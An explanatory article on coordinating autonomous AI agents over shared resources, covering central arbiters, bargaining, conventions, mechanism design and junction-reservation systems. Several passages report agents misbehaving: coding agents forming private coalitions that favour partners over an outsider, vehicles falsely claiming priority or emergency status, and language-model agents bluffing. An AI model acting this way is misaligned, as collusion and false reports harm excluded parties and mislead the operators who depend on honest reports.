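# Central Arbiters and Decentralized Negotiation for Coordinating Autonomous AI Agents

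## Shared resources and three ways to divide them

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for an owner without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless vans, trading programs and AI coding assistants. Such agents often compete for a shared resource, which several of them want but cannot all use at once, such as a road junction, a stretch of airspace, the order book of a stock exchange, or a computing service with limited capacity. There are three ways to settle who gets the resource, when, and for how long. One party can decide for everyone, the agents can bargain with each other, or all of them can follow the same rule.

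The difference shows when two driverless delivery vans from different companies reach the entrance to a narrow street at the same moment. One comes from the south and is heading straight on, and the other comes from the east and is turning right. Parked cars leave the street wide enough for only one van. Each van will stop partway along to unload, so whichever enters second may wait behind the other for several minutes.

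### One dispute, three solutions

Suppose the city runs a computer at the corner. Each van sends it a message, and the computer replies that the southern van goes first. That computer is a central arbiter, a single party whose decision settles competing claims on a shared resource. A traffic light does the same job with less information. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) describes designs in which approaching vehicles tell a junction manager where they are coming from, where they are going and how fast. The manager works out paths that do not collide and either commands the vehicles directly or gives them limits to stay within.

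The arbiter could also promise the street ahead of time, say to the southern van from 10:04 to 10:09. A promise of a resource for a stated time is called a reservation, and it can come from an arbiter or from a register that records claims.

A broker is an intermediary that matches agents or allocates a resource among them, often for a fee. A private company that runs the corner computer and charges for each slot is a broker. A broker that allocates the resource is also an arbiter, but one run as a business. If the broker only matches agents, for instance by finding someone willing to sell an earlier slot to the eastern van's owner, the buyer and seller still have to agree on terms.

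The vans could settle the matter by radio, without an intermediary. The southern van offers to wait if the eastern one will unload at the far end, where there is room to pass. The eastern van replies that its parcels are for the near end and offers a small payment instead, and the southern van accepts. In bilateral negotiation, two agents reach terms by exchanging offers, with no third party deciding. They can trade money, promises or changes of plan. In 2020, Mariani and colleagues described a still hypothetical case in which one vehicle persuades another to turn right at a junction, arguing that the other vehicle would still reach its destination and the turn would remove the conflict.

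The vans can also coordinate without communicating. Both have software that yields to traffic from the right, so the southern van waits when it detects the eastern one on its right. The rule is a convention, which agents follow because they expect the others to follow it. It is fast and takes little computation, but it doesn't always determine who goes first. If four vehicles arrive together on the four arms of a crossroads, each has another vehicle on its right.

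The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of conventions in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he counts a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation as a convention when five conditions hold and everyone knows they hold. Everyone conforms; everyone expects the others to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; everyone prefers that all conform if at least all but one do; and people would have been equally ready to follow some other rule in the same way. The last condition makes conventions arbitrary, since yielding to the left would also work if everybody did it.

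That proviso matters a good deal for machines from different makers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian practice of moving left. Each rule was good on its own, but when the two models were paired in simulated traffic, they failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 per cent), compared with 2 of 40 for base models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose rules that conflict, so the result is not an estimate of how often conventions would conflict on real roads.

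### Any workable order, or first place

How hard it is to coordinate the vans depends on what their owners want. If one company owns both and cares only that both rounds get done, either order is fine, and the only bad outcomes are that both vans enter and block each other or that both wait. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, meaning that there are several workable solutions and the parties need to choose the same one. If two rival companies own the vans, each would rather have its own van go first but still prefers going second to a standoff, so the companies have a conflict of interest as well as a need to coordinate. In the table, the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome for the southern van, and the second is its value for the eastern van.

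| What the vans do | Any order will do | Each wants to go first |
|---|---|---|
| Southern enters, eastern waits | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Eastern enters, southern waits | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Both enter | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Hammond and colleagues count agents as having a common interest only if they rank the outcomes identically. Two agents that each want the same prize are still rivals, even though their aims match in one sense. When agents have identical interests and can talk, coordination is almost trivial. One announces what it will do and the rest fit in, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. This fails between rival vans, because both will announce that they are going first.

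Without a signal or rule, rivals can do quite badly. Suppose each van enters with probability 2/3. The southern van then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from entering and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from waiting. The same is true of the eastern van, so neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and the pair is in equilibrium. Yet exactly one van enters in only four meetings out of nine, and each van averages 2/3, less than the 1 it would get by going second every time.

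A coin that both can see does much better. On heads the southern van enters, and on tails the eastern one does. One van always gets through, and each averages 3/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same calculation for two diners with different favourite restaurants, and gives traffic signals as an everyday example of such a shared device. Neither van gains by defying the coin while the other obeys it, because a van that enters out of turn meets the other at the entrance to the street. So an arbiter may need only to be visible to both sides, with no power to punish. That conclusion depends on the zeros in the table. If an aggressive van can count on the other to back out, it gains by defying the coin, and the arbiter needs some means of enforcement.

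Lewis's definition also fits conflicts poorly, since a van that would always like to go first does not share the other van's preferences. The economist Robert Sugden argued that rules can settle such contests too. Under the property rule he gives as an example, whoever already holds the disputed item fights for it and everybody else gives way. People may keep to that rule because others do, even though each would prefer that the others always gave way. Sugden's cases are conventions in the broad sense of rules that agents follow because they expect the others to.

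Real situations can fall between the two kinds or shift from one to the other. Hammond and colleagues note that a collision would harm two autonomous vehicles on the same road far more than risky overtaking could benefit either, so their interests are nearly identical. Mariani and colleagues treat merging onto a motorway as cooperative in normal traffic and competitive in very heavy traffic. Private cars compete for parking spaces, while cars in one fleet have a reason to share them sensibly and so may have little to negotiate about. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) recommends negotiation for agents that compete and serve different parties.

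### Costs that fall on somebody else

In the bargain by radio, the eastern van pays, enters first and unloads for ten minutes, and both companies are content. A bus then arrives behind them, and its passengers also lose the ten minutes, although nobody consulted them. This is an externality, a loss that an agent's choice imposes on others but that the agent does not bear. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), signed in Vienna, has a general rule against this. It requires drivers to avoid obstructing traffic and forbids them to inconvenience other people with noise, dust or smoke that they could avoid.

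Negotiation is especially prone to this problem because those who lose out may not be included in it. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of it among AI coding agents. Five agents, each rebuilding a different piece of software against a deadline, had to share one machine for running code. They could bid for time and message each other privately. Some formed coalitions and favoured a partner over an outsider whose request was much the same. Only three of the eight language models showed this behaviour, in 2 to 6 per cent of negotiation rounds. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' private arrangements left the group better or worse off.

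Arbiters and conventions also create externalities. For example, a traffic-signal computer that counts only the vehicles at its own junction may clear its queue by sending them into a street that is already full.

### Mixtures, and how large "central" is

Few systems use only one of the three methods. The Vienna treaty ranks arbiters above conventions. An official directing traffic overrides everything else, traffic lights override priority signs, and signs and signals override the general rules of the road. Drivers can also make private agreements. Austria's road code, as reproduced on the legal website Jusline, lets a driver with priority give it up if the driver makes this clear to whoever has to wait. The vehicle with priority could therefore wave the southern van through.

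Auctions combine negotiation with central arbitration. In the junction auctions that Mariani and colleagues survey, each vehicle bids for the road space it needs, and the manager lets the highest bidders through where paths conflict. The survey classes this as negotiation because vehicles choose their own bids, but the manager is also a central arbiter because it picks the winners. For junctions with no equipment, another proposal has the approaching vehicles elect one of themselves as leader, which then acts as manager for a set time.

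Some mixtures emerge only once the system is running. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts classic software agents, which shared resources through protocols and social conventions fixed beforehand by their designers, with agents built on language models, which coordinate through dialogue. In the coding experiment, the agents bid, talked, and then voted on an order, and a scheduler used their votes to allocate the machine. Their instructions made the bids the main criterion, but the agents also invented conventions, such as breaking ties by ascending task number, and some pairs agreed to take turns. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the mechanism an operator specifies is not always the one that allocates the resource. Design documents alone are therefore not enough to classify a system.

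Mariani and colleagues use "central" to describe how decisions are made, not the computing equipment, so an arbiter that runs on a hundred servers is still one arbiter. A city might have one arbiter per junction or one for the whole road network. If each junction has its own, that arbiter is central for the vehicles there, but no one is in charge of traffic between junctions. The junction computers then have the same problem the vans had, and can solve it by appointing a superior, by bargaining or by convention. Mariani and colleagues report that synchronising traffic lights to match demand can work well in part of a city but cannot help across a whole one.

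### Five questions for any arrangement

An arrangement that suits a street corner may suit a stock exchange badly. The same five questions apply to both.

1. **How much is wasted?** The narrow street may stand empty while two vans bargain, or while a reservation runs out unused. For junctions, Mariani and colleagues list average and maximum delay, throughput and queue length among the usual measures. It helps to have several, because a short average delay can hide one vehicle that waits a very long time. The effort of coordinating counts as well, including the messages and the computing.

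2. **What happens when a part fails?** In 1994 Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, reported mathematical models of how to assign tasks to processors. Centralised schemes had lower coordination costs but were more vulnerable when a processor failed. Decentralised markets were much less vulnerable and cost more to coordinate. A mixture may soften that choice: when a traffic light goes dark, the signs and the rule about yielding remain.

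3. **Who is favoured?** Malone and Crowston picture three workers who need the same machine. They could use it first come, first served, which means granting requests in order of arrival; they could have fixed time slots; a manager could decide; or they could bid. Each method is orderly, and each can put a different worker in front. Bidding favours whoever can pay, and a vehicle that keeps losing junction auctions may wait indefinitely, a condition that computer scientists call starvation. Yielding to the right favours whichever road happens to be on the right.

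4. **What must the agents disclose?** A junction manager needs to know each vehicle's route and speed. A bid gives away something about urgency. A convention may need no more than a view of the other vehicle. Disclosure can be partial, as in the coding experiment, where bids were public while the rules told agents to keep their remaining budgets and deadlines to themselves. An agent that must report its own urgency also has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

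5. **Who can capture the system?** Capture means that an arbiter's decisions come to serve its owner, or one group of users, at the expense of the rest. Malone and Crowston note that control of resources and power go together in organisations, and that managers sometimes use what they control in ways that are poor for the organisation as a whole. A broker that also owned one of the vans would have a plain motive to send it in first. So would an elected leader vehicle, which needs to cross the same junction as everybody else. Conventions have no arbiter to capture, but somebody writes the software that contains them, and a large fleet could make its own habits the rule that smaller ones must follow.

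## What theory says each arrangement can achieve

Economists and computer scientists have answered the question of waste more exactly than the other four. They compare what agents achieve under an arrangement with the best that an all-knowing planner could do for them. The baseline is a system with no arrangement, where every agent does whatever suits it best, because that shows how much an arbiter, a bargain or a convention could add.

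### Agents that choose for themselves

Two roads lead from a depot to a town. The upper road is long and wide and always takes an hour. The lower road is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the vehicles use it, so a trip lasts 30 minutes if half of them do and an hour if all of them do. The lower road is never slower than the upper one, so every vehicle takes it and every trip lasts an hour. A planner would send half the vehicles each way. Half the trips would still last an hour and the rest would last 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off. The economist Arthur Pigou described an example of this kind in 1920.

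The waste comes from an externality. A vehicle that joins the lower road counts its own x hours but not the delay it adds for the vehicles already there, which also totals x hours. If it had to bear both, it would compare 2x hours with one hour, and the traffic would split evenly. A toll equal to the added delay would therefore produce the same split as the planner, provided somebody knows the delays and can collect the toll.

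In routing, the price of anarchy is the total travel time when agents choose their routes selfishly, divided by the lowest total possible. In Pigou's example it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where the delay on each road rises linearly with its traffic. The proof first halves the selfish traffic on every road. With linear delays, this halved pattern is the best possible one for half the vehicles, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the original. Adding the other half of the vehicles, by any routes, adds at least another half of the original total. So even a perfect planner cannot reduce total travel time below 3/4 of the selfish total.

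The same theorem limits an effect that the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968, in which adding a road slows everyone down. In his example, two routes each combine a road that always takes an hour with a road whose delay in hours equals its share of the traffic. Vehicles split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. Adding an instant link between the routes lets vehicles take both variable-delay roads. Every vehicle does so, and each trip now takes two hours, exactly 4/3 as long as before.

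The limit disappears when delays rise more steeply. If the lower road in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours, it has almost no delay until it is nearly full. Selfish vehicles still all use it and take an hour, while a planner who diverts about a fifth of them reduces the average to 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio grows without bound as the power increases. For these cases, Roughgarden and Tardos give a different guarantee: total travel time under selfish routing is never more than a planner would need to route twice as much traffic. A planner therefore helps most where a resource works well up to some level of use and badly beyond it.

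### An arbiter that takes bids

Unlike a planner, which knows everything, an arbiter usually has to ask the agents for information, and they may lie. Suppose it has one slot to give, and three agents value the slot at 9, 6 and 2 euros. If the arbiter asks who needs it most, all three will exaggerate. If it sells the slot to the highest bidder for the amount bid, the first agent will try to bid just over 6 euros, but will have to guess that amount. If it guesses too low, the second agent gets the slot.

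In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Here the first agent wins, pays 6 and gains 3. It would still pay 6 if it bid 7, but it would lose the slot if it bid 5. The second agent could win by bidding 10, but it would then pay 9 for a slot worth 6 to it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) credits the rule to the economist William Vickrey and gives the general reason: a bidder's own bid never sets the price it pays, so misstating its value can only make it miss a good deal or win a bad one. The auction is therefore a truthful mechanism, an allocation rule under which no agent gains by misreporting what it wants. Agents also don't need to guess what their rivals will do.

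The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends this to many resources at once:

1. Each agent reports what every possible allocation would be worth to it.
2. The arbiter picks the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for everybody else.

Suppose there are two slots, one early and one late. A lorry needs both and values the pair at 10. Van A wants the early slot and values it at 7, and van B wants the late one and values it at 6. The vans win because their combined value is 13. Without van A, the lorry would get both slots, worth 10 to it. With van A there, the others get only van B's 6, so van A pays 10 − 6 = 4. Likewise, van B pays 10 − 7 = 3. Each van pays for its own externality, as the vehicles on Pigou's lower road would under the toll.

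VCG finds the best allocation, but it is hard for the arbiter to run. With ten slots, an agent might value each of 1,023 combinations differently. The arbiter must solve the allocation problem once with all the agents and once more without each winner. Each solution must be exact, because an approximate one can make lying worthwhile again. The arbiter also needs a way to collect payments, and the agents must trust it. In the auction for one slot, an arbiter that keeps the money could invent a rival bid of 8.99 and raise its income by almost half.

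Truthfulness also protects only against agents that lie alone. If vans A and B both report a value of 10, neither appears to make the others worse off, so both get their slots for free. A single owner could do this by registering two agents instead of one, which is much easier with software than with vans. Junction auctions depend on the same details, especially what the winner pays.

### Bargaining, and the price of private information

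Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory owner and the neighbours harmed by the factory's smoke would reach the efficient outcome whoever held the legal right. Economists had usually concluded that the owner should be liable for the damage. Suppose going first is worth 9 to van A and 6 to van B. If the city gives B the right to go first, A can buy it for 7.50 and both gain. If the city gives A the right, no price would suit both, so A keeps it. A goes first either way, and the city's decision affects only whether A has to pay.

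That argument holds only if each side knows roughly what the other would accept. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyzes what happens when neither does. One agent holds a reservation that it values at s, and another agent, which values the reservation at b, would like to buy it. Each knows only its own value and considers the other's equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, the reservation would change hands whenever b is greater than s. When the agents meet, b exceeds s half the time, by an average of 1/3, so the possible gains average 1/6 per meeting.

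Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can capture all of this if participation is voluntary (so neither side expects to lose by it), each side does best by acting on its true value when the other does, and no outsider adds money. A buyer who values the reservation highly can pretend to value it less to get a better price. To remove the incentive to pretend, the scheme must leave such buyers a profit, and it must do the same for sellers who would accept a low price.

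In the uniform case, these profits mean that a scheme can collect on average at most 2b − 1 from the buyer and must pay the seller at least 2s. Without a subsidy, the money collected has to cover the money paid out. This works only if b − s averages at least 1/2 over the deals that go through. Making every worthwhile deal gives an average of only 1/3, so some deals have to go, and it costs least to drop those with the smallest gaps. If trade happens only when the gap is at least t, the average gap is 1/3 + 2t/3, which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4. A gap that large occurs in 9/32 of meetings. The gains are then 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 per meeting, and

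9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84 per cent of what was possible.

Seven out of every 16 worthwhile deals fall through, but they are the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, a seller who values the item at s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the seller values the item at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade even though a deal could have benefited both.

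It is tempting to think that a trusted intermediary could fix this. It can't, at least not for free. For any bargaining procedure, one can imagine a broker to whom both sides report their values in confidence, and who then plays out the moves each would have made. The broker's scheme gives the same results as the bargaining, so a limit on all schemes with a broker is also a limit on all ways of bargaining, and the other way round. To make every worthwhile deal happen, the broker would have to put in an average of 1/6 per meeting, as much as the deals themselves are worth. And a broker who wants to make money does considerably worse than the two agents could do alone:

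| Scheme, with both values uniform on 0 to 1 | When the reservation changes hands | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b is greater than s | 100% |
| Best voluntary scheme without subsidy | b is at least s + 1/4 | 84% |
| Seller names one price, take it or leave it | b is at least (1 + s)/2 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | b is at least s + 1/2 | 50% |

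With the profit-seeking broker, half of the possible gains are lost. The broker keeps a quarter, and the two traders share the other quarter.

Other assumptions about values give other percentages, and the exact worst case was unknown for decades. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best voluntary, unsubsidised scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and exactly half for some distributions of values. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 31.7% and 73.6%.

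Experiments with human bargainers are consistent with this. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, McKelvey and Page (2000) found that bargaining was significantly less efficient when information was private than when it was complete, and that many negotiations broke down.

### Ways around the limit

The auction for one slot was fully efficient even though the values were private, because nobody owned the slot beforehand and so no owner had to be persuaded to sell. An arbiter can thus do better when it first hands out reservations than a market can do later when agents resell them. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that co-owners of an asset can pass it to whoever values it most, despite private values, if none of them owns too large a share. So two fleets with equal claims to a street may settle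 its use efficiently where a fleet that owns the street and one that doesn't would fail. The initial allocation therefore affects efficiency here, contrary to Coase's conclusion.

Having more participants also helps. In a market with many buyers and sellers, a rule that Aldridge attributes to the economist Preston McAfee identifies the efficient trades and, if necessary, drops the least valuable one, using that pair's bids to set prices for the others. Truthful bidding is then optimal, and nobody has to subsidise the market. Losing the least valuable trade is negligible among 50 pairs, but a lone buyer and seller may lose their only deal.

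*The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (Maskin, 1994) draws from this the general lesson that monopoly power is the obstacle to efficient bargaining, and that it fades as the number of agents grows. Maskin's example is beekeepers whose bees pollinate apple orchards. If each beekeeper can control which orchard the bees visit, a simple fixed-price contract is nearly efficient when there are many beekeepers and many growers. If the bees go everywhere, each grower does better by refusing to sign and benefiting from the pollination that others pay for. Maskin's remedy is to give beekeepers a legal right to charge non-signers the same fee. Clearing a junction similarly benefits everyone waiting behind it, so even a large population of bargaining agents may need an authority to make free riders pay.

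The remaining option is compulsion. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, compared private bargaining with a reasonable alternative, which is a fairer test than comparing it with perfection. One such alternative is an official who has the power to decide but knows very little. With the uniform values above, both sides value the reservation at 1/2 on average, so an official who moves it without asking them gains nothing on average, while bargaining can capture 84 per cent of the possible gains.

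Now suppose the buyer's value lies between 1/2 and 3/2 and the seller's still lies between 0 and 1. The official knows only these ranges and always gives the reservation to the buyer. This is the wrong choice in one case out of eight, and the loss is usually small. The official captures 96 per cent of the possible gains, against about 91 per cent for the best voluntary scheme, because neither party can refuse the official's decision. Maskin reports Farrell's point that the government could do better still by imposing a payment scheme that makes every worthwhile transfer happen, though the scheme might leave one party worse off than with no agreement.

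### Signals and social laws

Conventions require no bids or offers, but their theoretical guarantees are weaker. A convention can meet Lewis's five conditions without being the best rule available. For example, vehicles may keep yielding to the right where another rule would suit the streets better, because no vehicle gains by switching alone.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a more flexible idea in 1974. A device picks a combination of actions at random, with odds that everybody knows, and tells each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by disobeying, given what its instruction reveals about the others. For example, a driver at a traffic light sees only the lamp facing their own road, but can infer from a green light that the cross street has red. The coin toss for the narrow street was a simple version in which both vans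 saw the full result.

Hiding part of the signal can give better results than a public coin flip. Suppose two vehicles are about to merge. If both slow down, each gets 6. If one presses on while the other slows, the first gets 7 and the second gets 2. If both press on, each gets 0. Both slowing down gives the highest total, but it is unstable because either vehicle could then get 7 by pressing on. If a public coin flip decides which one goes ahead, each averages 4.5. Suppose instead that the light selects one of three combinations with equal odds: both slow down, only the first presses on, or only the second does.

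A vehicle told to press on knows that the other was told to slow, so it obeys and gets 7. A vehicle told to slow doesn't know what the other was told. It expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if it obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if it doesn't, so it obeys too. On average, each vehicle gets 5.

A self-enforcing signal can be unfair. On the narrow street, a light could send the southern van first nine times out of ten. That van would average 1.9 and the eastern van 1.1. The eastern van would still obey, for the same reason as with the coin. It would also do better than the 2/3 it would average with no signal. Whoever sets the odds can favour one side heavily before the other has any reason to stop cooperating.

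Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, argued for designing conventions in advance. They considered robots on a collision course that could appeal to a central arbiter or negotiate. They objected that with many encounters the arbiter may be "deluged by pleas", while negotiating robots would have to bargain at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no head-on collision can occur, so neither an arbiter nor negotiation is necessary. They wanted a law that minimizes the need for both, though they did not reject either.

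A mathematical test of the idea uses robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. One law makes all the robots follow a single winding route through every point. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need about n² steps to reach a neighbouring point, or 10,000 on a 100 by 100 grid. A second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first. Robots must give way at junctions to whichever arrived first, limit their turns, and follow a careful procedure for moving within each block. They must also be able to detect their immediate neighbours. When the grid is large and the robots are few, a trip that would take a lone robot n steps takes about 3n under this law. On the 100 by 100 grid, a 100-step trip would therefore take about 300 steps, compared with as many as 10,000 under the first law. The extra energy used is negligible because a waiting robot can switch itself off.

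Good laws of this kind are hard to find. A useful law must be strict enough to keep other agents from blocking a robot's plans, but loose enough to leave the robot a plan that reaches its goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that simple versions of yielding to the right quickly led to deadlock. They also proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But designers need to solve the problem only once, before the robots start to move.

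### How many links each arrangement needs

If 100 agents each report to one arbiter, the system needs 100 communication links. If every agent may have to negotiate with every other, it needs 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. With 1,000 agents, the figures are 1,000 and 499,500. A convention such as keeping to the right needs no links while the agents are running, but it does need a way to spread the rule beforehand.

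The comparison somewhat overstates the arbiter's advantage, because most agents never deal with most others. If each of the 100 agents deals with only four neighbours, negotiation needs only 200 pairwise links, and that number grows in proportion to the number of agents, as the arbiter's does. All of the arbiter's links also end at the arbiter, so its workload grows with the system, while each negotiating agent still has four neighbours to deal with. Link counts also don't measure how much data each link must carry. A yield message may take a few bytes, whereas a full VCG report on ten slots contains 1,023 values.

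### Assumptions that real agents break

The bound of 4/3 assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, which isn't true of a delivery fleet or a large cloud customer. If agents are large and each must send its whole load by one route, the worst case for straight-line delays rises to 2.5, even when the loads are equal. A fleet that can divide its vehicles among several routes has a reason to limit the delays its vehicles cause each other. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a version of their guarantee about twice the traffic for such fleets too.

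Auction and bargaining theory assume that an agent knows how much money a resource is worth to its owner, but many owners never give their agents such a number. Many do give them a budget, and an agent that values a slot at 9 but can spend only 5 will lose a second-price auction to an agent that values it at 6. Some departures from the standard model can help, though. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra euro is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found that fully efficient trade can then be possible.

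Agents built on language models also bargain in ways that the classical models leave out. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) points out that those models let the parties choose only prices and typically require the seller to know how buyers' values are distributed. Agents that talk can also explain, bluff or reveal too much. Giving them more information does not always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives a selected example in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 traded several resources. They achieved 50 per cent of the possible gains with the least information, 100 per cent with coarse information and 75 per cent with full information. This is a single selected conversation, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

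Equilibrium results also assume that agents act in their own best interest without mistakes. This assumption may matter less where the rules are good. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, subject only to a ban on loss-making trades. In a market where both buyers and sellers submitted bids, these traders came close to the efficiency of human traders, but only when the ban was in place.

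Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every programmer follows the social law and can count on the others to do so. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when different designers build the agents, some may find it irrational to follow a given law. A company can impose a traffic rule on its own warehouse robots, but a rule for public streets has to be one that rival companies would choose to follow, or somebody has to enforce it.

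Finally, the percentages for bargaining include only the two traders' gains, not the time that the bus passengers lost behind the eastern van.

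## Road junctions: a reservation manager compared with vehicles that negotiate

In 2008, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published two systems for getting driverless vehicles across a junction. In one, each vehicle reserves its crossing with a central arbiter at the junction. In the other, the vehicles settle the order among themselves by radio. The same group designed both systems and gave the vehicles much the same abilities, so the two are unusually easy to compare. All the delays, queues and crashes described below come from computer simulations or worked examples.

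### Reserving a path through the junction

The managed system comes from *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008). An approaching vehicle sends the junction's manager a request with its arrival time and speed, its lane, the turn it wants to make, its size, and how quickly it can speed up and slow down. The manager treats the junction as a grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the main experiments, and handles the request in four steps:

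1. It simulates the vehicle's trip across the grid and notes which tiles the vehicle would cover at each moment. In this first attempt, the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can.
2. It checks whether another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment.
3. If there is a conflict, it simulates the trip again with the vehicle crossing at a steady speed.
4. If either attempt is free of conflicts, it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the vehicle how to accelerate. If both fail, it rejects the request.

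Suppose a van heading north has reserved a tile in the middle of the junction for a fraction of a second. A car from the east requests a path that would put it on that tile at the same instant, and the manager rejects the request. The car slows a little and sends a new request. It would now reach the tile a second later, after the van has gone, so the manager confirms the reservation and neither vehicle has to stop. The manager works first come, first served, so the van keeps its reservation however urgent the car's trip is.

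This basic rule needed several changes before it worked, even in simulation. A queued vehicle that expected to speed up soon could reserve tiles that the vehicle in front needed. The front vehicle then couldn't go, and it blocked the one behind. To prevent this, the manager estimates each vehicle's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After rejecting a request, the manager ignores requests from vehicles farther back in that lane until the one in front has a reservation.

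An early version also made vehicles hold a constant speed inside the junction, so a vehicle that had slowed down while waiting crossed slowly and occupied its tiles for longer. This slowed the next vehicle even more, and in heavy traffic the junction eventually jammed. Letting vehicles accelerate as they crossed fixed this.

### Claiming a path without a manager

A manager needs a computer and a radio at every junction, an expense that is hard to justify where few vehicles pass. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) presents a system for quiet junctions that needs no equipment there.

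Each vehicle starts to broadcast when it comes within 75 metres of the junction. Its message, a Claim, contains its identification number, its lane and turn, the times at which it will enter and leave the junction, and whether it has already stopped there. It repeats the Claim until it has crossed. If it can't arrive as planned, it broadcasts a Cancel message or a new Claim. Two Claims conflict if the vehicles' paths are incompatible and their times overlap. Each vehicle works out who goes first by applying the same rules in order:

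1. A vehicle that has stopped at the junction goes before any vehicle that is still moving towards it.
2. If both are moving, the one that would leave the junction sooner goes first.
3. If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first.
4. If neither is on the other's right, a vehicle going straight on goes before one that is turning.
5. If they are still tied, the vehicle with the lower identification number goes first.

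A vehicle that loses looks for the next period it could win and claims that instead. It must broadcast a Claim for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters, so that the other vehicles have time to receive it.

Although the vehicles settle right of way among themselves, they hardly negotiate. None makes an offer or asks for anything in return. A Claim is an announcement, and the vehicles use a shared convention to decide between competing Claims. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues deliberately avoided dialogue because radio messages between moving vehicles can arrive late or not at all. The managed system leaves more room for bargaining, since its manager may answer a request with a counter-offer.

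Both systems rely on what vehicles report about themselves. A vehicle has little reason to lie about its lane, its turn or the time it will leave, because other vehicles plan around those details and a lie could cause a crash. But a vehicle with a clear road ahead can gain by falsely claiming to have stopped, because rule 1 gives stopped vehicles priority over moving ones. The protocol does nothing to prevent this. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest checks at random junctions, much as police enforce traffic law today. A digital signature on each message would show who sent a false Claim, but someone would still have to observe the vehicle to know the Claim was false. So a junction without an arbiter may still need an outside authority.

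In the managed system, as in the negotiated one, vehicles have the most to gain from lying about the information that gives them priority. Dresner and Stone added a field to the request that marks an emergency vehicle. While an emergency vehicle approaches, the manager gives reservations only to vehicles in its lane, which clears the queue in front of it. Any vehicle could benefit from setting that field, so a working system would need something like a secret key that only real emergency vehicles hold.

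### Delay in light and heavy traffic

Dresner and Stone first compared reservations with traffic lights at a junction with one lane in each direction, no turning, and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h). At about one vehicle per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds, and queues reached the edge of the simulated area. A reservation manager with a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

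In a fuller simulation with three lanes in each direction, turns, and the 24 by 24 grid, the average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. Delay under the manager was never more than a second above the delay in an unattainable ideal case where vehicles could pass through each other. The traffic lights were a fairly weak baseline, though, because they ran on fixed cycles regardless of traffic.

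A finer grid does not always reduce delay. With two lanes in each direction, a 3 by 3 grid caused more delay than a 2 by 2 grid because vehicles travelling in opposite directions both needed the middle row of tiles. Finer grids also need more computation, which grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested the unmanaged system at a junction with one lane in each direction, where 30 per cent of vehicles turned. They compared it with a four-way stop and with a traffic light that used the best of ten timing patterns.

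| Vehicles per second | Unmanaged system | Four-way stop | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Almost no delay | About 3 seconds in the lightest traffic | About 18 seconds |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | Some delay, but few vehicles stop | Queues form | Almost unchanged |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | Most vehicles have to stop first | Deadlock | Slightly longer delay |
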